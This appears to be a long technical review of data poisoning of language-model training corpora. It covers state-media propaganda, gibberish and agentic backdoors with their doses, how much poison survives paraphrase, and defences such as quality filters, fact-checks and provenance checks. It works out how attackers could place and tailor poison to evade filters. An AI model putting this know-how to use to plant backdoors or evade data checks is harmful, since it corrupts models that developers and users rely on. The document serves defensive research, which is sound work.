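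The lab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because the network published most of them after December 2023, the training cutoff of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B. It tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab could not get the model to reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

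The RT result is strong evidence that at least one copy of the article was in Meta's training data. It isn't evidence that the model treats the claim as true, since the lab had it continue a text, not assess one. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

One comparison suggests that quality filters may even favour state propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nvidia's Nemotron corpus for documents from 306 domains that he associated with Pravda. He found 30 per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. A general preference for professional news prose could explain this, since the older test found that a filter scored reliable and unreliable outlets about equally. Brandizzi's list is also very broad. His counts go back to 2013, and he classed only 2.68% of the documents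 he found in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. Without a count of ordinary news in both parts of Nemotron, the fifteenfold difference is weak evidence about propaganda in particular.

### Whether "poison" is the right word

Most Chinese state media was written for human readers, and much of it predates chatbots. It doesn't fit the definition of poison, because its writers didn't set out to change a model. Waight and colleagues compare its effect to data poisoning but believe the influence has so far been unintentional. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it to discredit media they oppose.

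The Pravda network is a better candidate. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is evidence of an ambition, but it doesn't establish who directs the network or whether its operators care more about training or search.

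The Pravda network copies most of its articles from other sites, so the same paragraph may be ordinary propaganda on a state broadcaster's site, where people read it, and training-data poison on a Pravda site that hardly anyone visits. No classifier could distinguish the two from the text alone.

### What a filter would have to know

Developers could filter for copied official text instead of judging intent, by comparing their corpora with a collection such as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which contains 118 million state media articles. The comparison would find official wording on unofficial sites, as Waight and colleagues' search did, but it would also flag text by critics who quote a speech at length and historians who reprint it.

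Another option is to judge what a page argues. For *SWARM* (2026), people assessed whether search results in nine languages supported any of twenty Russian propaganda narratives. Of the 2,183 pages kept, 15% came from sites on a propaganda blocklist. Such assessments could help train a classifier, but someone has to list the narratives first, and the list would miss new ones.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) used a blunter method to filter the training data of a model for 34 European languages. They removed sites on several blacklists, including domains under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They then sorted that text into 200 topics and discarded the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Because this method filters by topic, it would discard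 an independent journalist's account of the war along with the official one. The team didn't test the model for political bias, so the benefit is unknown.

Bergmanis and colleagues justified such a broad cut by noting that Russian law punishes opposition to the war, which leaves the official view overrepresented in Russian text. Deleting propaganda can't fully correct this imbalance, because it doesn't restore the missing criticism. Suppose 100 official and 100 critical articles cover an event, and censors remove 80 of the critical ones. The official share rises from 50% to 83%. A filter that then removed half of the official articles would lower the share only to 71%.

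A filter would also need a rule for which institutions may influence a model. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies similarly shape models' answers about national vaccine schedules by publishing consistent text in their country's language. Most developers would want to keep that text, but a program that looks for coordinated official wording could fail to distinguish a vaccination schedule from a party script.

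## Poison that filters and rewriting do remove

Some poison works only if a document contains particular characters, which often make no sense. Filters are more likely to catch this poison than to catch state media, which influences a model through its ordinary meaning and so can be well written. Rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, is also more likely to remove it.

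### A hidden behaviour that no document contains

The clearest success for a quality classifier comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which used poison to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The method teaches the model to answer one secret, meaningless prompt with one particular meaningless response.

The owner could simply put the prompt and response into the dataset, but a developer might find them there or stop the model from repeating its training text. The team therefore used indirect poisoning, in which the training text contains neither. Each text that a model trains on shifts its internal weights slightly in some direction. The team calculated the direction that would make a model more likely to give the secret response, and then searched for other texts that would shift the weights in nearly the same direction.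 If *g*ₛ is the direction for the secret and *g*ₚ the direction for a poisoned text, the search maximises

cos(*g*ₛ, *g*ₚ) = (*g*ₛ · *g*ₚ) / (|*g*ₛ| |*g*ₚ|),

which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A model that had never seen the data would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching the secret responses as well as the largest model did.

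The texts don't make sense, since nothing in the search required them to. One contains the words "fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative East vs Adam". The team ran the poison through a quality classifier from Nvidia, which rated all of it low quality. Much of the surrounding training text came from FineWeb-Edu, which had already passed a classifier, but the team added the poison after that filtering. A developer who filtered the data again could have removed the poison.

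This was an easy test, because Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to write natural text. They also don't report how much ordinary text the same classifier rates as low quality. They suggest a perplexity filter as a second defence, but the average perplexity they give, 8.6, would be low even for good prose. The figure may be a logarithm, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400.

Nobody seems to have tried to make such poison read well. Requiring grammar and sense would leave fewer texts to choose from, so they would probably match the secret's direction less closely. Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they hid the name in their James Bond examples. The resulting examples were in broken English and worked about half as often.

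But some classifiers would do worse than Nvidia's. When run on its own, DCLM's classifier accepted nine in ten pages from a crawler trap that serves strings of unconnected words. People easily recognise garbled text, but a classifier that counts words and pairs of words may never have learned to reject it.

### What the 250 documents looked like

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000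 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model learned to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An average document had about 500 characters of real text (roughly 125 tokens) and 650 random tokens, so more than four-fifths of it was noise.

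A perplexity filter could hardly miss a page like that. Suppose the real text has a perplexity of 40 and a model gives each random token a probability of one in 200,000, which is what random picks from a vocabulary of that size deserve. The perplexity of the whole document is then

exp((125 × ln 40 + 650 × ln 200,000) / 775) ≈ 50,000.

But FineWeb, C4 and DCLM don't use a perplexity filter, so their other filters would have to catch these documents. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data and left filtering to later work.

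The estimate that about 6,300 planted comments would yield 250 poisoned pages uses a survival rate from short, fluent comments but a target of 250 from documents full of gibberish. Nobody has tested an attack that combines that survival rate with that target.

The pattern extends beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on documents that switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned documents determined whether the backdoor worked, and their share of the data hardly mattered. In one version of the experiment, which used batches containing only poison, a strong effect took four batches of 1,024 documents, well over 250. Packing poison so tightly makes each document less effective, so far fewer might be enough if they were scattered.

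The study also didn't show that these backdoors last. Fine-tuning the model on German questions with English answers almost eliminated the backdoor. This test favoured the defence, because the examples trained the model directly against the backdoor behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them.

### Where the low doses come from

The gibberish attack predates the 250-document result. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poison from pretraining lasts through fine-tuning. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth tried to manipulate the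 model's beliefs, for example to make it prefer HP printers to Epson ones or claim that California is larger than Texas.

After fine-tuning, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. Because pretraining is expensive, the team looked for the lowest effective dose only for their most potent attack, which teaches a model to write gibberish. It still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens. The later figure of 250 documents also comes from a gibberish attack.

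Poisoning may not always fade as it did for Graf and colleagues, who tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a consistent bias in beliefs after fine-tuning, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their poison imitated chat transcripts and covered 100 comparisons, so the two experiments differ in more than model size.

The 2024 paper didn't test any filters, but it predicted that planted beliefs and repeated prompts would get past most of them, because both are in English and free of stray web code. It also predicted that a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish.

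### Why false claims need more documents

It is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, because any nonsense counts as success. Teaching it a false claim is harder, because the output has to be specific and the claim has to compete with other pages. The available measurements suggest that 250 documents often won't be enough to teach a false claim.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. Slocum and colleagues, who typically needed thousands of documents, also tested whether the documents had to be different. They kept the amount of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. Belief in plausible falsehoods was just as high, but belief in one highly implausible falsehood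 fell from 80% to 50%. These are fine-tuning results, so they don't give a number for pretraining either.

A backdoor does not need strange text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then fine-tuned them on clean data to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The best poison was ordinary technical prose that stated, as if documenting a routine procedure, that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain harmful command.

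With 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. This implies a success rate of at least 8% per attempt. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure over 32 attempts was only 10.5%, though the two triggers were tested on different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. Poison that stated the rule in prose worked at least as well as poison that imitated chat transcripts.

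The dose was about 100 million tokens, 240 times the amount in the 250 gibberish documents. The effect was still above zero at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the gibberish dose. A modest number of fluent documents may therefore be enough to have some effect, but Hu and colleagues needed far more for a reliable one. They too added the poison after filtering.

### What remains after a paraphrase

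Quality filters keep or drop a page without changing it. Rewriting changes the page's words, so it can remove poison from text that a filter has accepted. Some developers rewrite untidy web pages to make better training text.

Graf and colleagues tested how often poison from the four attacks in the 2024 study remained after rewriting. They inserted the poison into pages that had passed the Dolma 3 filters, split the pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

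| Inserted poison | What they looked for | Pages | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Claim that favours one company | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Garbled response after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of a question | The repetition | 310 | 1.0% |

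The instruction to paraphrase explains most of this pattern. A paraphrase should keep a paragraph's meaning but may change any of its words. The claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault favours Citroën however it is worded. Random characters have no meaning to keep, and a competent writer would cut a sentence that merely repeats the one before it, so the rewriting model can remove both without recognising an attack. But a false claim is part of the paragraph's meaning, so the instruction gives the model no reason to remove it.

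A language model judged whether a claim was still present in any wording, while a program applied a stricter check, looking for exact matches of the trigger and the repeated question. The stricter check suits those attacks because they depend on exact wording, and the gap between 65% and 1% is too large for this difference to explain. Some pages kept the claim but lost its question-and-answer layout, and only 34.3% kept both.

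These rates determine how many comments an attacker must place. If 6,300 comments are enough to get 250 through the filters, a further loss of 34.7% means the attacker needs about 9,600. At a survival rate of 1.2%, the attacker needs 525,000, even if garbled comments pass the filters as easily as fluent ones. Rewriting offers this protection only if the new version replaces the old one, since a developer who trains on both keeps the original poison.

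Rewriting could even help a false claim pass a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that pages score higher after a model rewrites them in the style of Wikipedia. If a developer rewrites pages before filtering them, the developer's own model does the polishing that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

### Harmful answers without their triggers

The harmful answer remained on 70.0% of pages and the trigger on 6.7%, so at least 63% of the pages kept the answer after losing the trigger. Those pages are still poisoned, but they now train the model to answer harmful requests from anyone, not only from people who use the trigger. A developer would notice this more easily than a backdoor because ordinary safety tests would reveal it.

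Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, measured how training on rewritten poison affects models. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on data for five backdoor attacks. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of which were harmful and had no trigger. They compared a plain paraphrase with a method that also shows the rewriting model similar, harmless examples to imitate. The table gives the average share of harmful requests the models complied with.

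| Poison | No rewriting | Plain paraphrase | Paraphrase guided by harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 74.6% | 41.0% | 30.7% |
| Without a trigger | 69.1% | 61.9% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrase nearly halved the success of the backdoors but did little against the examples without triggers, and nothing for either Llama model. This fits the idea that rewriting changes the wording of a text but keeps its meaning.

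Still, 41.0% is high for attacks whose triggers should mostly have disappeared. Some of the triggers were probably readable phrases, such as the name "OpenAI", which a paraphrase would not need to change. The test also counted any harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger, so a model that had become generally harmful would count as backdoored.

The guided method helped against both kinds of poison because it makes each example more like harmless text. That works when the poison is recognisably harmful, such as instructions for a crime. A wrong dosage in a calm medical article already looks like the harmless examples, so the method would probably leave it unchanged, though Halloran and Bhatt didn't test false claims.

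Some poison contains neither a claim nor a strange string. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers deleted the answers that referred to Britain and had a different model paraphrase the rest. Other models fine-tuned on the paraphrases still came to favour the United Kingdom. Since no single answer contained a claim or a strange string, the preference must have come from slight tendencies spread over thousands of answers. By default, though, every example in the training set was poisoned, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The method could therefore work for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning set, but probably not for someone who plants a few hundred web pages.

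### When robustness to tailoring matters

Tailoring can't help much where fluent poison already passes easily. It could at most have doubled the share of pages with planted comments that passed the Dolma 3 quality classifier, but it brought no significant gain. It could probably help a false encyclopedia entry even less against FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which keeps most text of that kind.

An attacker has much more to gain from tailoring text to a filter with a strict threshold. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 8% of FineWeb, so tailoring could in principle let about 12 times as much poisoned text through. The simple rewriting that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried fell far short of that, but they didn't use the classifier's scores to improve their text, as a determined attacker might.

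Some genres score badly even when well written, as news and product pages do with DCLM's classifier. An attacker therefore gains a lot by making a false news story or fake review look like another genre, just as the chocolate tea review passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier once it resembled an encyclopedia entry. A classifier whose scores were unaffected by such changes would make these attacks considerably harder.

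A filter's robustness matters most against poison that needs an odd form, if the filter rejects nearly all of that poison until someone tailors it to pass. The attacker also has less freedom to revise such text, since gibberish rewritten to read well no longer teaches a model to write gibberish. It is unknown how much of the hidden behaviour that *Winter Soldier*'s texts teach would survive if someone rewrote them until the classifier accepted them.

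## Checking truth and source instead of style

A filter that rejects garbled text leaves well-written falsehoods in the corpus. To remove them, a developer has to check whether a document is accurate or where it came from. The easiest approach is to have a small language model label documents for accuracy, since developers can use these labels just as they use quality scores. But existing labels measure accuracy only partly or not at all.

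### Labels for facts and correctness

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, made an early attempt to score the factual content of web text separately from its style. They showed GPT-3.5 pairs of passages and asked which one contained "more facts and trivia", with a preference for specific or obscure facts over common knowledge. From 250,000 such comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to give each text a score *s*, such that

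P(text B wins against text A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

A text that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

This score measures how many facts a text seems to contain. The word "trivia" in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 pick out facts about fictional worlds. An invented clinical trial full of exact doses and percentages would probably score higher than an accurate leaflet with few numbers. Changing "oxygen" to "nitrogen" in the photosynthesis passage would add an error but leave the number of stated facts the same. GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers on 92% of 1,600 pairs that they had chosen for their clear differences, but that test was about the density of facts, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 would spot errors.

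*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring truth. It labels 23.6 billion web documents for "technical correctness", using five main grades. The lowest is for documents with significant errors. The highest is for flawless content, but its description also mentions formal proofs, precise calculations and mastery of the material. Because of these extra criteria, a correct, simple page about leaves would be unlikely to earn the top grade, and a false page full of equations might seem to qualify.

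The team had Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, label about 100 million documents, then trained a half-billion-parameter model to imitate it. They compared both models' labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On technical correctness, the large model's kappa was 0.52 for random documents and 0.51 for scientific and technical ones, the lowest of the twelve categories. The small model's kappa was 0.72 and 0.75, respectively.

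The small model's better result is odd, because it must store far fewer facts than the large model it learned from. Perhaps the label depends mostly on features that are recognisable without knowing the subject. Or the small model may have smoothed out random variation in the large model's labels. The measure was also lenient, since each model could give two labels and any overlap counted as agreement. Six people also labelled documents, but only for subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level, so the study doesn't show how well the correctness label matches human judgement.

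Hojel and colleagues used the label to select medical text. They required one of the two highest grades, some visible reasoning, and a suitable format such as academic writing. The fake research reports in the medical poisoning study have that format, but the grade they would get is unknown.

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes newer annotation models that give 18 labels to each document, in any of 57 languages. None of the labels is meant to measure accuracy. "Content quality" refers to writing and presentation, and "content integrity" to completeness and technical quality. A label for commercial bias might catch a page that praises one car maker throughout, but probably not a single comment at the bottom of a long article.

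| Annotator | Parameters | Label closest to accuracy | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Amount of facts and trivia | about 2 |
| Hojel and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Technical correctness | about 4 |
| Idahl and colleagues | 4 billion | Completeness and technical quality | about 10 |

The teams used different chips, so the times are only roughly comparable, and the first figure assumes documents of 1,024 tokens. Even the slowest of these models could label a billion documents in about 10,000 GPU-hours, which is little compared with the compute needed to train a large model. A bigger annotator would have learned more facts but would need much more compute. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed 1.4 documents per second on each GPU, or about 200 GPU-hours per million documents. Size alone would not make the labels reliable either,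 since all six language models used to look for Poison Fountain's errors agreed poorly with human readers.

### Running code and looking up claims

A computer can test code directly, most simply by checking whether the software and functions it calls exist. This catches invented commands, but Poison Fountain's code passed such checks at least as often as real code did, because most of its errors are in logic or in the use of real commands. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking what programs do as well as what they import. For the program that saves a list only when the list is missing, a test could supply a list, try to save it, and find that nothing was stored.

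Whoever writes that test has to know what the program should do. A language model could infer this from names and comments, though it would sometimes guess wrong. Tests that come with the code are not independent evidence, because the person who uploaded the code may have written them too. This is a practical concern because Slopinator, a tool described by Zhang and colleagues, already packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Many unpoisoned files also can't run without other files or special equipment, so a strict check would discard them.

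Computing time is probably the smaller problem. If each test took ten seconds on one processor core, 10,000 cores could test a billion files in less than twelve days.

For prose, a checker can compare claims with a trusted reference. An encyclopedia would be enough to correct "nitrogen" in the photosynthesis passage or to show that Fort Worth has no team called the Astros. The method is weakest on subjects that the reference barely covers, which are often the ones where a few false documents can outnumber the true ones. There, a developer has to decide whether the checker should treat claims missing from the reference as false. If it does, it will reject accurate text about anything new or obscure, but otherwise it will accept inventions. The medical knowledge graph treats missing claims as false, and it flagged more than half of the harmless passages.

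Small error rates also add up over a page. Suppose a page makes 20 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another. The page then avoids a false alarm with probability

0.99²⁰ = 0.82,

so a rule that drops any page with a rejected claim would lose 18% of such pages. To lose only 2%, the checker would have to reject no more than about one true claim in a thousand.

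A developer could instead delete the rejected claims and keep the rest of the page. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes such a process, which filters incorrect claims out of documents and merges the remaining claims into a new training set. With the same 1% error rate, this would lose 1% of the true claims instead of 18% of the pages. But it could damage some useful text, such as a page that corrects a myth, which usually has to state the myth for the correction to make sense. The study also used the process for fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a web corpus.

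### Who published the text, and when

Provenance, the record of where a document came from, who published it and when, can help when no one can check the document's claims. A developer might keep text from established publishers and give less weight to unknown sites. Some developers already filter by source. Bergmanis and colleagues, for instance, removed domains under EU sanctions from TildeOpen's training data.

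A web address can keep its good reputation after its owner changes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains that the datasets still linked to. A filter that accepts only reputable publishers also has less and less text to draw on, because more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully restricted to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

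Asking a language model to judge sources has had mixed results. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents labelled with web addresses and instructions to ignore untrustworthy ones. When asked directly, all the models could identify the better sources. But when the only document that answered a question was untrustworthy, such as a piece of fan fiction, every model relied on it more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one.

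The models generally did worse on 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. Another possible reason is that two news sites differ less in reliability than an encyclopedia and fan fiction do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A filter could also avoid the main failure if the model only rated each source and an ordinary program acted on the rating.

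A site's reputation says little about the comments that strangers leave on it. Graf and colleagues propose three measures for this problem but did not test them:

- **Separate treatment of comments.** The extraction program could remove comments or send them to a filter of their own. A filter would then judge the claim about gravity in Australia on its own 37 words, without the page around it. Removing all comments would be simpler, but developers would lose useful explanations, and forum pages consist almost entirely of users' posts.
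- **Less weight for open pages.** Developers could flag or downweight pages that let anyone post without an account. These were 23% of the pages with comment systems in the team's sample. Since only 3.4% of all pages had such systems, the measure would affect less than 1% of the web. It would not stop someone who was willing to register.
- **Comparison of snapshots.** A program could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag new comments. This might reveal a sudden wave of similar comments across thousands of sites. Ordinary discussions also grow between crawls, however, and a new page has no earlier copy. The comparison would have to come before duplicate removal, which may discard the older copies.

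Developers can also block sites that people have publicly identified as sources of poison. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such disclosures because they don't depend on the text's content. But 88.5% of the generated text they found in Common Crawl came from the two sites of Iocaine's developer, which no Reddit post had disclosed. A blocklist that names only Poison Fountain's own address would also miss its volunteers' sites.

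### One billion documents and 250 poisoned ones

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and a checker removes 90% of the poisoned documents and 2% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Removed | 225 | about 20 million |
| Remaining | 25 | about 980 million |

Only about one in 89,000 of the removed documents is poisoned, because clean documents are far more common. A document's removal is therefore almost no evidence that someone poisoned it. People could not review the removals by hand either, because 20 million documents at one minute each would take a full-time reader more than 160 years.

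The loss may still be acceptable. DCLM's classifier drops about 90% of the pages that reach it, so losing a further 2% would matter little if the loss were spread evenly across subjects. The benefit could also be large. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so 25 would probably be too few for that attack.

The attacker can respond by placing more text. To get 250 poisoned documents past the checker, an attacker would need to place an average of 2,500 at a catch rate of 90%, or 25,000 at 99%. Writing that many is easy, but placing them is more work. By Graf and colleagues' survival estimates, an attacker who needed 6,300 comments without the checker would need 63,000 with one that catches 90%. Site owners would also notice a campaign of that size more easily.

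The checker would make belief manipulation even less practical. It would raise the number of comments the attack requires from about 30 million to 300 million, which is more than four for every page that accepts comments in a crawl the size of June 2026's.

### What a truth check would remove by mistake

A filter that checks claims against references would mistakenly remove new findings most often, because a correct discovery can contradict every existing reference. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. Doctors mostly blamed stress and acid, so a filter that relied on textbooks would have marked the new claim as false.

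A checker with an outdated reference could remove a larger share of the accurate documents on a new drug than of the false ones. This would raise the false share of the remaining text on that drug, as can happen with a quality filter that favours one format. A developer who looked only at the overall loss of 2% would not notice.

When a claim is disputed, the choice of reference largely decides whether a checker accepts it. A checker that relied on official sources in each language would favour the governments whose media already dominate some of the training text. If the checker instead removed every disputed claim, the model would learn little about the dispute.

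Checks based on reputation would be hardest on small publishers. A local newspaper or a patients' group may be the only accurate source on its subject but have no established reputation. Removing it would leave fewer true documents on the kind of rare topic that is easiest to poison.

Some poisoned text would pass even a perfect fact-checker because its statements are true. The correctly labelled texts about James Bond are one example, and the data for inductive backdoors can be another. Checking the source might still help if many of the documents came from a few new sites, but not if they came from many ordinary ones.

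### Why robustness matters again

Tailoring text to a filter that checks style gains an attacker little if fluent poison already passes. Tailoring could gain more against a filter that checks truth. If that filter stops 90% of ordinary falsehoods, 10% survive without tailoring, and an attacker who learned to evade the filter could raise that rate up to tenfold. If tailoring raised it to 50%, 125 of the original 250 documents would survive instead of 25, and the attacker would need 500 placements for 250 survivors instead of 2,500.

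A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes could give false reassurance, so developers would also need to measure it on text that someone had deliberately revised to deceive the checker. Making the checker robust to such text could bring a large improvement.

The average catch rate can also hide how the failures are distributed. Documents that make the same false claim will tend to pass or fail together, so a checker that catches 90% of all poisoned documents might stop nine campaigns out of ten and miss every document in the tenth. If each campaign had 250 documents, an average of 25 per campaign would still get through, but the tenth campaign would get all 250 of its documents through.

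Attackers have less freedom against a truth check than against a style filter, because they can change the wording but must keep the false claim they want the model to learn. If the checker can reliably look up that claim, better writing won't get the text past it.

A check's robustness depends on how much of the evidence the attacker controls. An attacker who writes a document can make it look expert, which might get it wrongly labeled as technically correct, and one who uploads a program can supply tests that it passes. Rewriting the document does not change an independent reference, a test the model's developer wrote, or the date a crawler first fetched the page. But a reference collected from the open web would also need protection from poisoning.
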